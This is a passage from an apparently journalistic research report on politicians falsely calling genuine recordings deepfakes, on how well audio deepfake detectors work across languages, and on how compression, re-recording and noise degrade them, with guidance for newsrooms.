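None of these rulings concerns whether the recordings are real. A court spokesman explained in *Programan para el 3 de diciembre audiencia de nulidad en querella* (Quintero, 2026) that the two sides would present evidence against Ochoa only at a trial. Even then, the judge would have to decide whether Ochoa had slandered López or revealed secrets, which might not require a forensic test. The recordings have not yet been proven real or fake, so it would be wrong to cite them as an example of the liar's dividend.

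### Two kinds of denial in Argentina

In August 2025, leaked recordings attributed to Diego Spagnuolo, then head of Argentina's national disability agency, described alleged bribes in the purchase of medicines. President Javier Milei's government fired him, and Milei later said that everything Spagnuolo said was a lie.

Calling a statement a lie is different from calling a recording fake. Genuine recordings would show that Spagnuolo made the accusation, but he could have been wrong or lying. Officials might also have taken bribes even if the voice is not his. Investigators could test the accusation through contracts, payments and witnesses without settling whether the audio is genuine. Milei's remark does not authenticate the recordings, since a politician may respond to an accusation in the news without knowing where it came from.

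### Do false denials work?

The best evidence that politicians gain from false denials comes from the United States. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments run with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it.

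In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript. They then saw either no response from the politician or one of two denials, written by the researchers, that called the story false. One denial stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other accused political opponents of inventing the story. The researchers then asked participants whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

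The table gives the change in support compared with saying nothing, in standard deviations. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Type of denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| "My opponents invented this" | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

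In the 2021 text group, about 44% of participants said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. False denials also won more support than apologies in a separate experiment. However, false denials did not consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, so some participants may just have wanted a reason to stay loyal.

Denials were much less effective against video, except in the 2022 result. Schiff and colleagues suggest this was because more people had heard of deepfakes by then, or because the recent midterm elections had made participants more partisan. The denials were also worded differently. Politicians shown on video claimed that someone had made a deepfake, while those in the text version only denied the story, which may have sounded more plausible.

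None of the experiments used audio, so they cannot show how well a denial works against a leaked phone call. Denying audio might work about as well as denying video, because listeners hear the politician's own voice, or more like denying text, because they cannot see who is speaking. Voice cloning has become far cheaper since 2022, which probably makes denials of audio more believable now. It is also unclear how far American reactions apply to voters in Tamil Nadu or Tegucigalpa.

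### Why denial pays where nobody can check

Another experiment found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gains, according to a summary of the study by Schiff and colleagues. This matters most in places with little capacity to verify recordings, because there may be no fact-check.

Suppose a false denial gains a politician *B* votes if nobody disproves it and loses them *C* votes if somebody does. On average, denying beats saying nothing when the chance of exposure is below *B* / (*B* + *C*). That threshold is 50% if the gain and loss are equal, and 25% if the loss is three times the gain. The chance of exposure may well be above 25% for a candidate filmed by several people at a rally, but it may be close to zero for a little-known district candidate.

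False denials seem to be common among the cases that reach experts. A third of the cases WITNESS's service received in 2024 involved politicians falsely calling genuine content AI-generated, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah. The share among all disputed recordings could be much lower, since the service receives mainly hard cases. Nobody knows how many denials succeeded because no expert examined the recording. Some disputes remain unresolved even after experts examine the recording, as with the call between Peter Obi and Bishop Oyedepo.

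In Ghana, when forged news cards (graphics carrying a media outlet's logo) circulated, newsrooms reposted them with a large "FAKE NEWS" stamp. Politicians and their supporters then began putting the same stamp on any card they disliked, including genuine ones. GHOne responded by adding recordings of politicians' statements to its cards so that people could hear them. This works only as long as listeners trust GHOne's audio, which politicians can also call AI-generated.

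## How well do audio detectors work outside English?

On a standard English test, good public detectors have error rates of around 1%. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on speeches from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, and the best one flagged 42% of the genuine clips as synthetic. Detectors also fail in English when a clip comes from an unfamiliar cloning tool or microphone, so these errors may not be due to Portuguese. Most studies cannot fully separate the effects of these factors from the effect of language.

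### From sound file to score

Most recent detectors first convert a recording into a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements, usually 16,000 per second. Many process only about four seconds at a time. DF-Arena-1B, the best detector in the Brazilian test, processes only the first four seconds of a recording. If a forger cloned one word ten seconds into a genuine speech, the detector would miss it unless someone cut the recording into short pieces and tested each one.

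A speech model then turns the waveform into features, which are numbers that describe the sound. A common choice is XLS-R, which its developers trained on recordings in many languages without labels marking which were genuine. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Um and Kim, 2026) tests a version that describes each clip with 2,048 numbers. Older detectors such as AASIST skip the speech model and work directly from the waveform.

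A smaller program called a classifier then combines the features into a single score, which the detector compares with a threshold. Developers train the classifier on clips labelled genuine or synthetic. The speech model may have been trained on plenty of Hindi, but these labelled clips are usually in English or Chinese.

Suppose higher scores mean a clip is more likely to be genuine. Write *s* for a clip's score and *t* for the threshold, so the detector labels a clip synthetic when *s* < *t*. Two error rates depend on *t*:

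False-alarm rate FA(*t*) = genuine clips with *s* < *t* ÷ all genuine clips

Miss rate M(*t*) = synthetic clips with *s* ≥ *t* ÷ all synthetic clips

Raising the threshold catches more fakes but also causes more false alarms. At some threshold, *t₀*, the two rates are equal, and their shared value is the equal error rate:

EER = FA(*t₀*) = M(*t₀*)

Guessing gives an EER of 50%. The spoof rejection rate, or catch rate, uses only the synthetic clips:

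SRR(*t*) = synthetic clips with *s* < *t* ÷ all synthetic clips = 1 − M(*t*)

A detector that labels every recording in the world synthetic has an SRR of 100%.

### A thousand clips, fifty of them synthetic

A detector with a fairly low error rate can still be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Imagine that a newsroom tests 1,000 clips, of which 50 are synthetic, with a detector that is wrong 10% of the time on both synthetic and genuine clips. It flags 45 of the synthetic clips and 95 of the 950 genuine ones, so only 45 of the 140 flagged clips, or 32%, are synthetic.

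DF-Arena-1B caught about 75% of the Brazilian fakes but also flagged 42% of the genuine clips. If 50 of 1,000 clips were fake, it would correctly flag about 37 fakes and wrongly flag 399 genuine clips, so only about 9% of the flagged clips would be fake. That share would rise to 84% if the detector missed only 1% of fakes and wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine clips. Removing obviously genuine clips beforehand would also help.

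### Sixty-six languages and eleven detectors

Borodin and colleagues published the broadest test across languages in March 2026. They generated 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages with 24 open-source synthesizers, then ran 11 public detectors on it. Each detector used the same threshold for every language. They pooled six existing test collections of genuine and synthetic speech, five in English and one in Chinese, and set each detector's threshold at the point where it misclassified both kinds of speech at the same rate, known as the equal error rate (EER).

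The table gives the catch rates for seven languages. The middle column is the median, the rate of the sixth-best detector out of 11.

| Language | Synthesizers | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0.81% | 12.89% | 93.33% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1 | 0% | 9.81% | 100% |
| Hindi | 2 | 0% | 6.59% | 98.18% |
| Telugu | 1 | 0% | 0.73% | 100% |
| Marathi | 1 | 1.43% | 66.26% | 99.77% |
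| Nepali | 1 | 0.07% | 26.90% | 99.92% |
| Swahili | 1 | 0.22% | 28.09% | 99.62% |

These detectors range from catching nearly all Swahili fakes to catching almost none. A detector that does well in one language can also do badly in a neighbouring one. For example, df_arena_500 caught 95% of the Marathi fakes but only 5% of the Nepali ones.

Ten of the 11 detectors tested by Borodin and colleagues had a slightly higher mean catch rate across the 45 low-resource languages than across all 66. One of them, tcm_add, averaged 51% on the low-resource languages and, by subtraction, about 34% on the other 21. Borodin and colleagues write that several models degrade noticeably under low-resource conditions, but their averages don't show that detectors are generally worse in those languages. The most likely reason for the higher rates is that many low-resource languages have only older or cruder synthesizers,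 whose output is easier to catch than a better tool's would be.

The detectors that caught the most fakes also reject many genuine clips. The detector with the best average, aasist3, caught 90% of the fakes, but its EER on the calibration pool was about 41%, so at the threshold used in the test it rejects about four in ten genuine clips from that pool. The four detectors with the highest average catch rates all had pooled EERs between 33% and 41%. Their high catch rates may partly be because they tend to call unfamiliar speech synthetic.

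In the Brazilian test, AASIST, an earlier relative of aasist3, flagged 91% of the synthetic clips. That figure is misleading on its own, because AASIST also flagged 90% of the genuine clips and so did no better than guessing.

Borodin and colleagues could not measure false alarms in each language because their collection contains no genuine speech. They left it out deliberately, because if the genuine clips had come from an existing collection, a detector could have separated them from the generated ones by microphone or background noise. Their decision is reasonable, but it means the study cannot show whether a detector that catches 99% of AI-generated Swahili clips would also label all genuine Swahili speech as fake.

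The test also doesn't fully separate the effect of language from other factors. Swahili, Nepali and Marathi each have a single synthesizer, so a detector's result may reflect that program more than the language. In the study's comparisons that use the same synthesizer across languages, catch rates still differ greatly. With Indic-TTS, for example, one detector's rates for Hindi and Odia were 75 points apart. But the researchers used each synthesizer's default voice for each language, so the speaker often changed too. They also chose the most illustrative pairs, so these are a poor guide to the typical gap.

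Swahili is the only African language among the 66. Hausa, Yoruba, Bengali, Urdu and Tamil are all missing.

IndicSynth, a collection of synthetic speech in 12 Indian languages, fills some of the South Asian gap but again has no genuine speech. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper about its own detector, reports that it caught 741,577 of 741,594 IndicSynth fakes (99.998%) in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. The fakes came from only three tools, and the paper acknowledges that it does not measure false alarms on Indian-language audio. IndicSynth's creators paired samples with genuine speech from another collection and found EERs from 8% to 93% for three older detectors. An EER of 93% means that the detector's scores are almost entirely reversed, generally rating fakes as more likely to be genuine than real speech.

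### What happens when the test includes genuine speech?

*SpeechFake* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing only the language. The researchers trained two detectors on English and Chinese, then tested them on 46 languages, keeping the generation tools the same as in training. The results below are EERs after the longer of two training runs.

| Test language | AASIST, no speech model | AASIST with XLS-R features |
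|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| Chinese | 3.48% | 0.29% |
| Spanish | 3.74% | 0.12% |
| Hindi | 20.25% | 0.98% |
| 37 smaller languages, pooled | 4.93% | 0.23% |

Hindi was the hardest of the nine languages with separate results, and using XLS-R, a multilingual speech model, cut the Hindi error rate by about 95%. This is the best evidence that such a model helps a detector cope with a new language. It doesn't show that a newsroom can expect 1% errors in Hindi, because a forger may use a tool missing from the developers' data. The genuine clips also came from Common Voice volunteers, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell the volunteers' microphones from clean synthetic sound.

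Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, report equal error rates of 3.91% to 5.65% for a detector built on Whisper, a multilingual speech-recognition model. They too trained their detector on English and Chinese, and they tested it on Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Korean from the SpeechFake collection. They did not test it on Hindi, the language on which Huang and colleagues had their worst results.

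Unfamiliar audio-generation tools reduce accuracy much more. *XMAD-Bench* (Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors separately in seven languages, including Arabic and Spanish. Accuracy was usually close to 100% when the test used familiar tools. When the speakers, the tools and the source of the genuine recordings all changed, a detector based on wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from the same family as XLS-R, fell to 95% accuracy in Spanish, 75% in Arabic and 70% in English. Another Arabic detector was right only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

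Detectors scored lower on English than on Arabic here, but the tools differed from language to language, so the figures can't be used to rank the languages. In a separate experiment in the same study, detectors trained on five other languages were tested on English and Mandarin. The wav2vec 2.0 version scored 99.97% with familiar tools, so changing the language alone barely lowered its score. With new tools and sources, it scored 89%.

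Detectors do worst on clips that people have posted online. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected genuine and fake recordings of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven social media platforms. All 11 detectors they tested had equal error rates (EERs) of about 40% to 50%, although most had scored below 8% on the standard English test. More than 19 of the collection's 28 hours are in English and Chinese, so unfamiliar languages cannot explain most of the failure. Three detectors had EERs of 34% to 46% in English, 37% to 47% in Hindi, 35% to 49% in Portuguese and 35% to 66% in Spanish.

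Those language figures are rough because the Hindi and Spanish samples are small. Some labels may also be wrong, because the researchers counted certain clips as fake when the words clashed with the speaker's known views, though they checked these clips against reliable sources and dropped the doubtful ones. The platforms had also compressed the audio, which can hide traces of synthesis. Detectors' performance fell similarly on Deepfake-Eval-2024, an earlier collection of real-world fakes that spans 52 languages. Their ability to separate real from fake audio was about 50% lower there than on earlier benchmarks, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026).

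The recordings in the Brazilian study are the closest match to those that election fact-checkers see. Gris and colleagues took 2,000 genuine clips of 40 speakers, balanced by gender and region, and made fakes with ten cloning and voice-conversion tools. DF-Arena-1B had an EER of 33.8%, compared with 1.14% on the standard English test. The two older detectors had EERs of 50% and 54%. These EERs already use the threshold that balances false alarms and misses on the Brazilian clips, so moving it would reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

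The cloning tool and the amount of altered speech affected the results more than the speaker's gender or region. Edits to part of a sentence were harder to detect than fully synthetic speech. In one set, a language model picked a small change that reversed the meaning, such as replacing "approved" with "rejected", and a cloning tool regenerated only the changed words. This is a concern for anyone who checks politicians' speeches, because most detector tests use fully synthetic clips.

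### Why language can confuse a detector

The features a detector measures vary with a clip's language as well as with how the clip was made. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one feature averages 6 in genuine English speech and 4 in synthetic English speech, so a detector trained on English would set its threshold at 5 and flag anything lower as synthetic. If the same feature runs three points lower in Hindi, genuine Hindi averages 3 and synthetic Hindi 1, and the detector flags both. If it runs three points higher in Swahili, the averages are 9 and 7, and the detector passes both.

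The scores for genuine and synthetic speech differ by two points in all three languages, yet the detector catches nearly all synthetic speech in Hindi and almost none in Swahili. A similar pattern could explain the extreme figures in Borodin and colleagues' table. If so, setting a new threshold for each language would solve the problem. It would not help where the gap between the scores has shrunk, as seems to have happened in the Brazilian test.

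Kim and colleagues found evidence for the language shift in real detectors. They used SEA-Spoof, a collection of genuine and synthetic speech in Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay. They measured the distance between languages with a separate language-identification program, which placed similar-sounding languages close together. For all six speech models in the study, the further apart two languages were, the higher the EER tended to be when a detector trained on one was tested on the other. With XLS-R, the average EER was 11.7% when one language was South Asian and the other Southeast Asian, compared with 3.3% when both came from the same group.

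Some speech sounds are also more useful than others for detecting fake audio. Nallaguntla, Fursule and colleagues (2026), in *Segmented vs. Contextual Phoneme Encoding for Cross-Language Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors on German, English and Spanish and tested them on five other European languages. Simple vowels were the most useful, with an equal error rate (EER) of 5.2% on their own, compared with 17.5% for affricates, such as the "ch" in "church". Speech in some languages may therefore contain more of the sounds that help detectors, though nobody has shown this for Hausa or Bengali.

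Pauses were almost as informative as vowels. When the researchers cut out each speech sound and analysed it separately, the equal error rate (EER) was 12%, but it rose to 36% once they removed the silences. For detectors that analysed the whole sentence, it rose only from 4% to 6%. A detector that relies on silence may be picking up how a collection was recorded, and could stop working on audio from a different microphone.

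Other results suggest that language matters less. In *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024), English was one of the hardest languages for several detectors. AASIST's error rate was 26% in English and 3% in Croatian, perhaps because English has more and better voice generators. *BabelFake* (2026), which tested audio-visual detectors in five European languages, found no language consistently harder or easier than the others. *AUDDT* (2025), however, reports about 80% accuracy on two mainly European collections and 26% on a Japanese one, and suggests that patterns in fake audio may transfer only between related languages. The evidence for this is weak because there was only one Japanese collection, and its recordings may differ from the others in many ways besides language.

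These studies indicate that language causes errors, especially when a detector has no multilingual speech model or was trained only on languages distant from the one in the clip. An unfamiliar tool or recording source can cause at least as many errors, even in a familiar language.

### Subtracting the language

If the language shifts the features, developers can try to measure the shift and take it out. Kim and colleagues call their method language orthogonalization. The language-identification program describes each clip with 256 numbers, *g*. Using genuine speech from the training languages, the method learns a table of weights, *W*, that predicts a clip's features, *X*, from *g*. It chooses the *W* that minimises

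‖*X* − *gW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

summed over the training clips in the first term. The second term discourages extreme weights, and *λ* sets how strongly. The detector then works with what the language could not predict:

*X*′ = *X* − *gW*

In the invented example, this would subtract the three-point shift for Hindi and return the averages to 6 and 4. The method needs no recordings in the new language, so it is attractive for languages with no labelled fakes.

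The gains are useful but modest. When the detectors were trained on five languages and tested on the sixth, the average EER fell from 4.08% to 3.73%. When they were trained on one language and tested on the other five, it fell from 14.67% to 12.44%. XLS-R improved more than average in that harder test, from 11.56% to 7.77%. But some transfers got worse. For languages in the same group, XLS-R's EER rose from 3.33% to 4.05%, possibly because the subtraction also removed some evidence of synthesis.

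Training on more varied languages reduced errors more than orthogonalization did. With XLS-R and two training languages from the same group, the equal error rate was 10.82%, and orthogonalization cut it to 6.44%. With one South Asian and one Southeast Asian language, the rate was 3.03% without orthogonalization. A developer who can afford recordings in one more language should probably buy them before trying orthogonalization.

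All these figures come from one collection, which contains no African or Latin American speech. The method corrects for language but not for unfamiliar cloning tools, so it would probably not have fixed the detectors that failed on social media clips.

### Training on local speech

A more direct remedy is to train the detector on genuine and synthetic speech from the place where people will use it. *SEA-Spoof*, which introduces a collection of more than 300 hours of paired genuine and synthetic speech, found that existing detectors lost much of their accuracy on the collection and that further training on it improved them substantially. The improvement may not carry over to fakes made with other tools.

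Realistic training recordings can matter as much as local ones. Li and colleagues trained the same XLS-R detector on eight different collections and tested each version on their social media clips. The version trained on the standard 2019 English set had an EER of 49%. Training on SpoofCeleb, which is also entirely English but uses recordings made outside the studio, lowered the EER to 28%, which is still far too many errors to settle a dispute.

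South Asia now has several collections to train on:

- Bengali has *BanglaFake* (2025), with 13,796 genuine and 12,796 synthetic clips. One type of generator made all the fakes, so a detector could do well by recognising that generator alone.
- For Indian English, Kumar, Verma and More (2025), in *IndieFake Dataset*, offer 27 hours of genuine and synthetic speech from 50 people. That would suit a recording like the second Thiaga Rajan clip better than American speech does.
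- Urdu has had less attention, although Owais, Jadoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake audio detection in low-resource languages*, made it the subject of a case study.

A dataset of synthetic speech in languages other than English need not take years to build. *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (2026) describes one that covers up to nine Indian languages and four generators. It has 1,000 synthetic clips for each combination of language and generator, 800 for training, and takes its natural speech from an existing collection.

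No known public collection for deepfake detection is devoted to a sub-Saharan African language, but much of the recorded speech needed to build one exists. *Voice of a Continent* (2025) lists a set with roughly 600 hours each of Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, far more than Common Voice holds in any of them. *Swivuriso* (2025) has 3,000 hours in seven South African languages. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces open recordings in more than 20 African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Akan (which includes Twi).

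In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) generated more than 2,500 hours of synthetic speech while working on Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa, at under 1% of the cost of recording people. They wanted to improve speech recognition, but developers of detectors need the same kind of material.

Simply combining the genuine and synthetic recordings would be a mistake, for the reason Borodin and colleagues gave. If the genuine Hausa came from phones and the synthetic Hausa from clean studio voices, a detector could score 99% by detecting phone noise, then label as genuine any fake played over a phone. Developers would need to match the speakers, words and recording conditions, and to keep audio from some cloning tools out of training and use it only in the final test.

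### What could a newsroom use?

A newsroom can measure a detector's false alarms without making any fakes, by running it on genuine recordings in the same language as the disputed clip, preferably of the same politician and of similar quality. If the detector shows its scores, the staff can also set their own threshold, for example one that flags only 5% of the genuine recordings. They would still not know how many fakes the detector misses.

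A handful of recordings is too few to measure how often a detector flags genuine audio as fake. If it flags none of *n* genuine clips, the true false-alarm rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 6% for 50 clips, 14% for 20 and 78% for two. Dubawa compared the disputed Tinubu voice notes with two genuine speeches, a sensible precaution that gives very little evidence of how often the tool is wrong. Cutting one speech into 50 pieces does not produce 50 independent clips, because the pieces share a speaker, a room and a microphone.

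This kind of local check matters even more for commercial detectors, because Borodin and colleagues tested only public ones. Their figures do not show how well Hiya's or Hive's products would work in Swahili or Nepali.

The table summarizes the test results for the main languages in this report and how a newsroom could use a detector in each. None of these results would justify relying on a detector alone to decide whether a recording is AI-generated.

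| Language | What researchers have tested | What a newsroom could use |
|---|---|---|
| English | Error rates near 1% on a standard test; EERs of 34–46% on social media clips | Several detectors, after a check on the same politician's genuine speech. IndieFake has Indian voices. |
| Spanish | 0.12% EER with familiar tools; 35–66% on social media clips | An XLS-R detector. *HISPASpoof* (2025) offers Spanish material for further training. |
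| Brazilian Portuguese | Best EER of 34% on political speech, with 42% of genuine clips flagged | The Chamber of Deputies clips, which are public, to test a detector before relying on it |
| Arabic | 75% accuracy for the best detector with new tools and sources | A detector's result as a lead only |
| Hindi | 1% EER with familiar tools; 37–47% on social media clips | An XLS-R detector with further training on SEA-Spoof |
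| Tamil | Included in the orthogonalization tests | The same approach as for Hindi |
| Bengali | Nearly all fakes from older tools caught by one company's detector; false alarms not measured | BanglaFake's genuine clips to measure false alarms |
| Urdu | One dedicated case study | Genuine speeches, to measure false alarms first |
| Marathi and Nepali | Catch rates from about 0% to almost 100%, with one synthesizer each | A detector's result as a lead only, after a check on local speech |
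| Swahili | Catch rates from 0.22% to 99.62%, with one synthesizer | WAXAL's genuine speech to measure false alarms |
| Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Twi | No known separate results | Open genuine recordings to measure false alarms; native listeners and source tracing for the verdict |

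## What happens to detectors when a clip has been forwarded or re-recorded?

Compressing a clip, re-recording it or adding music changes much of what a detector measures, even when the words stay the same. Re-recording mostly makes fakes look genuine to detectors, while some kinds of compression make genuine speech look fake. A single clip can go through several of these changes. For example, someone might clone a candidate's voice, save a clean audio file and send it as a WhatsApp voice note. A recipient then plays it aloud and records it on a second phone, and someone else adds music and posts the result on TikTok, where a fact-checker finds it.

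### Compression by a messaging app

Cloning software leaves small irregularities in the sound, many of them at high frequencies or too faint to hear. A codec, the program that compresses an audio file, saves space by discarding detail that listeners will hardly miss, which can include these irregularities. How much it discards depends mainly on the bit rate, the amount of data it keeps for each second of sound.

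In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) compressed three collections of genuine and synthetic speech with MP3, AAC or Opus, chosen at random for each clip. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) of one large detector, XLS-R-2B, at each bit rate in kilobits per second.

| Collection | Uncompressed | 96 | 48 | 24 | 12 |
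|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 (studio speech) | 0.15% | 0.22% | 0.59% | 4.28% | 15.72% |
| In-the-Wild (public figures) | 1.32% | 1.37% | 1.50% | 1.71% | 6.18% |
| Fake-or-Real | 1.01% | 1.06% | 3.71% | 9.80% | 35.67% |

Compressing the audio to 96 kilobits per second made almost no difference to the error rate, but at 12 kilobits per second the rate was more than four times as high in every collection. Messaging apps compress voice notes heavily to suit slow connections, so the results at lower bit rates probably better reflect how detectors perform on voice notes.

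WhatsApp voice notes use the Opus codec, and a detector can still work on Opus audio. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a detector designed for poor connections that had an equal error rate of 0.29% on Opus speech, its lowest across six codecs. The test did not send clips through WhatsApp.

Compression can also cause false alarms. Gris and colleagues converted Brazilian recordings to MP3 or OGG, the file type WhatsApp uses for voice notes, and ran the detector DF-Arena-1B on them. It wrongly flagged 18.7% of the genuine clips after MP3 compression and 94.8% after OGG. About three-quarters of these clips had already gone through speech-enhancement software, which can itself cause false alarms, but this was true for both formats, so it doesn't explain the gap. An OGG file can contain Opus or an older codec, and Gris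 and colleagues don't specify which they used.

An earlier detection contest produced the opposite result. In *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), error rates were lower for OGG than for MP3 or M4A, and only slightly higher for clips that the organisers had compressed twice than for those compressed once as OGG. The two findings may be compatible, because an EER is calculated at whatever threshold suits each format, whereas Gris and colleagues seem to have kept one threshold throughout. If OGG compression moves every score towards "synthetic", as a change of language can, a fixed threshold will flag nearly every OGG clip.

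Codecs that use neural networks cause more detection errors, because many cloning tools use the same kind of codec to produce their final audio. A detector that has learned to recognise such a codec may flag genuine speech as fake if an app has compressed it with that codec. Across seven neural codecs, XLS-R-2B's equal error rate on the Fake-or-Real clips averaged 51%, no better than guessing.

Abdullah and colleagues then trained a detector on compressed copies of genuine and fake speech. This cut the average error on compressed Fake-or-Real clips from 42% to 10%. On the In-the-Wild clips of public figures, the error stayed at about 23% for compressed copies and rose from 8% to 18% for uncompressed ones. In-the-Wild is the closest of the three collections to election material, so this training is less promising than its overall average suggests.

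### Phone lines, internet calls and radio

A traditional phone line carries nothing above 4 kHz, so it removes any traces of cloning at higher frequencies. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) trained simple detectors on clean speech and tested them under seven conditions, including Opus compression, GSM mobile calls and an ordinary phone line. A detector using 36 measurements of each clip had an equal error rate (EER) of 9.5% on clean speech and 23.5% in the harder test. The EER of a detector using only four measurements, all describing the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, rose from 17.0% to 22.9%.

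Error rates for the four measurements varied by 3.4 percentage points across the seven conditions, compared with 13.1 for the full set. But an error rate of 23% is far too high to decide whether a clip is genuine. The test also used cloning tools absent from the training data, so the phone lines and codecs did not cause all the added errors. One of the older tools in the training data reproduced the resonance almost exactly, at an average of 660 Hz compared with 666 Hz in genuine speech, and a good modern clone may do the same.

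During an internet call, the app suppresses background noise and echo before compressing the speech, some data may get lost on the way, and the receiving app adjusts the volume and may fill in missing frequencies. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent English and Chinese speech through seven services, including WeChat, Zoom and Telegram. A detector trained on the original files had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.42% on untransmitted files and 13.79% on average after transmission, ranging from 6.79% to 20.40% depending on the service. Training it on matched pairs of clips from before and after transmission reduced the average after transmission to 6.77%. A genuine leaked call would also carry marks of this processing, so they are not evidence of forgery.

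Radio poses a different problem. anlen and Wojciak describe a suspected walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan's civil war for which detection models gave inconclusive results. Radio speech occupies a different range of frequencies from most training recordings, so the models had been trained on little audio like it.

### Played aloud and recorded again

When a clip is played aloud and recorded on a second phone, the loudspeaker weakens some frequencies, the room adds echoes, and the microphone alters the sound again. WITNESS received the alleged Evo Morales conversation as a re-recording of this kind. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* by playing and re-recording genuine and synthetic speech in six European languages with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone.

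The best detector's equal error rate (EER) rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Almost all the additional errors were missed fakes. The share of fakes the detector caught fell by 29 to 42 percentage points, depending on the cloning tool, while it still accepted about 98% of the genuine speech. Adding moderate noise to the original files changed the results by at most about three points, so the echoes and lost frequencies probably do more damage than noise.

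Adding simulated echoes to the training speech lowered the equal error rate on re-recorded clips to about 11%. This figure is probably optimistic, because the echoes came from the same rooms as the test recordings. Other detectors make the opposite mistake and flag every re-recording as fake, because they learned from some older training collections to link poor sound with fakes.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayFactor*, report that a detector designed for re-recorded speech had an EER of 3.05% on one English collection, compared with 11.86% for an earlier detector. But they count re-recorded genuine speech as an attack, which makes sense for voice login, whereas a fact-checker needs to know whether the voice in a re-recorded leak is real.

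A separate test on Chinese speech comes closer to answering that question. The detector caught 97% of re-recorded fakes when only the cloning tool was new to it, 83% when only the playback and recording devices were new, and 74% when the tool and the devices were all new. The test included no genuine speech, so it does not show how many genuine leaked recordings the detector would wrongly flag as fake.

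### Noise, music and a second voice

In Hong, Jiang and colleagues' *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), a detector's equal error rate (EER) on Mandarin rose from 0.83% for clean speech to 16.24% when the speech was ten times as powerful as the background noise. Training on noisy examples lowered the EER on noisy speech to 2.55% and slightly lowered it on clean speech. But the same cloning tools were used in training and testing. The detector without noise training had an EER of 24.84% on speech from eight unfamiliar generators, and Hong and colleagues did not test whether noise training would lower it.

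Cleaning up a noisy clip before testing it can make the result unreliable. When Gris and colleagues ran genuine speeches through one enhancement program, the detector DF-Arena-1B classed 98.9% of the results as fake. Such programs may partly regenerate the speech, so a detector could correctly find synthetic audio in a clip of something the politician really said.

Music and overlapping voices also make detection harder, and these noise tests don't cover them. In anlen and Wojciak's report, loud music hid useful evidence in a clip attributed to Georgia's president, while a clip attributed to Russia's president was easier to assess because it had one speaker and no background noise. Overlapping voices made it harder to analyse a supposed phone call between an Indian politician and a YouTube influencer. The description fits the Maliwal–Rathee call, which two Indian detectors classed as AI-generated.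 If one voice in a call is cloned and the other is real, a single score for the whole recording may be wrong about one of them.

### Clips from social media

A clip may have gone through several of these changes by the time it reaches social media. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Open-source detectors did only about half as well on this collection as on earlier benchmarks.

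Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). Their real accuracy may be lower, because fakes that most commercial tools missed were less likely to enter the test. Where outside sources could not settle whether a clip was fake, Chandra and colleagues labelled it fake only if they could hear something suspicious and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

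Those results describe software from 2024, but detectors have also done badly in later tests on shared clips. The error rates of 40% to 50% on the multilingual ML-ITW collection date from 2026. *Fake Speech Wild* (Xie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on Chinese-language audio from Bilibili, YouTube, Douyin and Ximalaya, where many accounts openly used AI voices. The best detector trained on existing public collections had an EER of 17.23%.

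Adding noise and other artificial distortions to the detector's training data raised that figure to between 18.8% and 27.4%, although the same training helped on the In-the-Wild clips. Adding a small amount of real audio from the four platforms lowered it to 12.55%, and combining that with noise training gave 11.58%. Noise training seems to work when the added noise resembles the noise in the clips the detector will be used on, which a developer can't know without collecting real clips.

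WITNESS could not reach a conclusion in three cases, from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela, because the recordings were of such low quality. The Nigerian case is probably the Obi–Oyedepo call, since anlen and Wojciak cite a 2023 post by Peoples Gazette, which published the call. If so, specialists with better tools than Nigerian newsrooms had in 2023 could not determine whether it was genuine either.

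### A few synthetic words in a real speech

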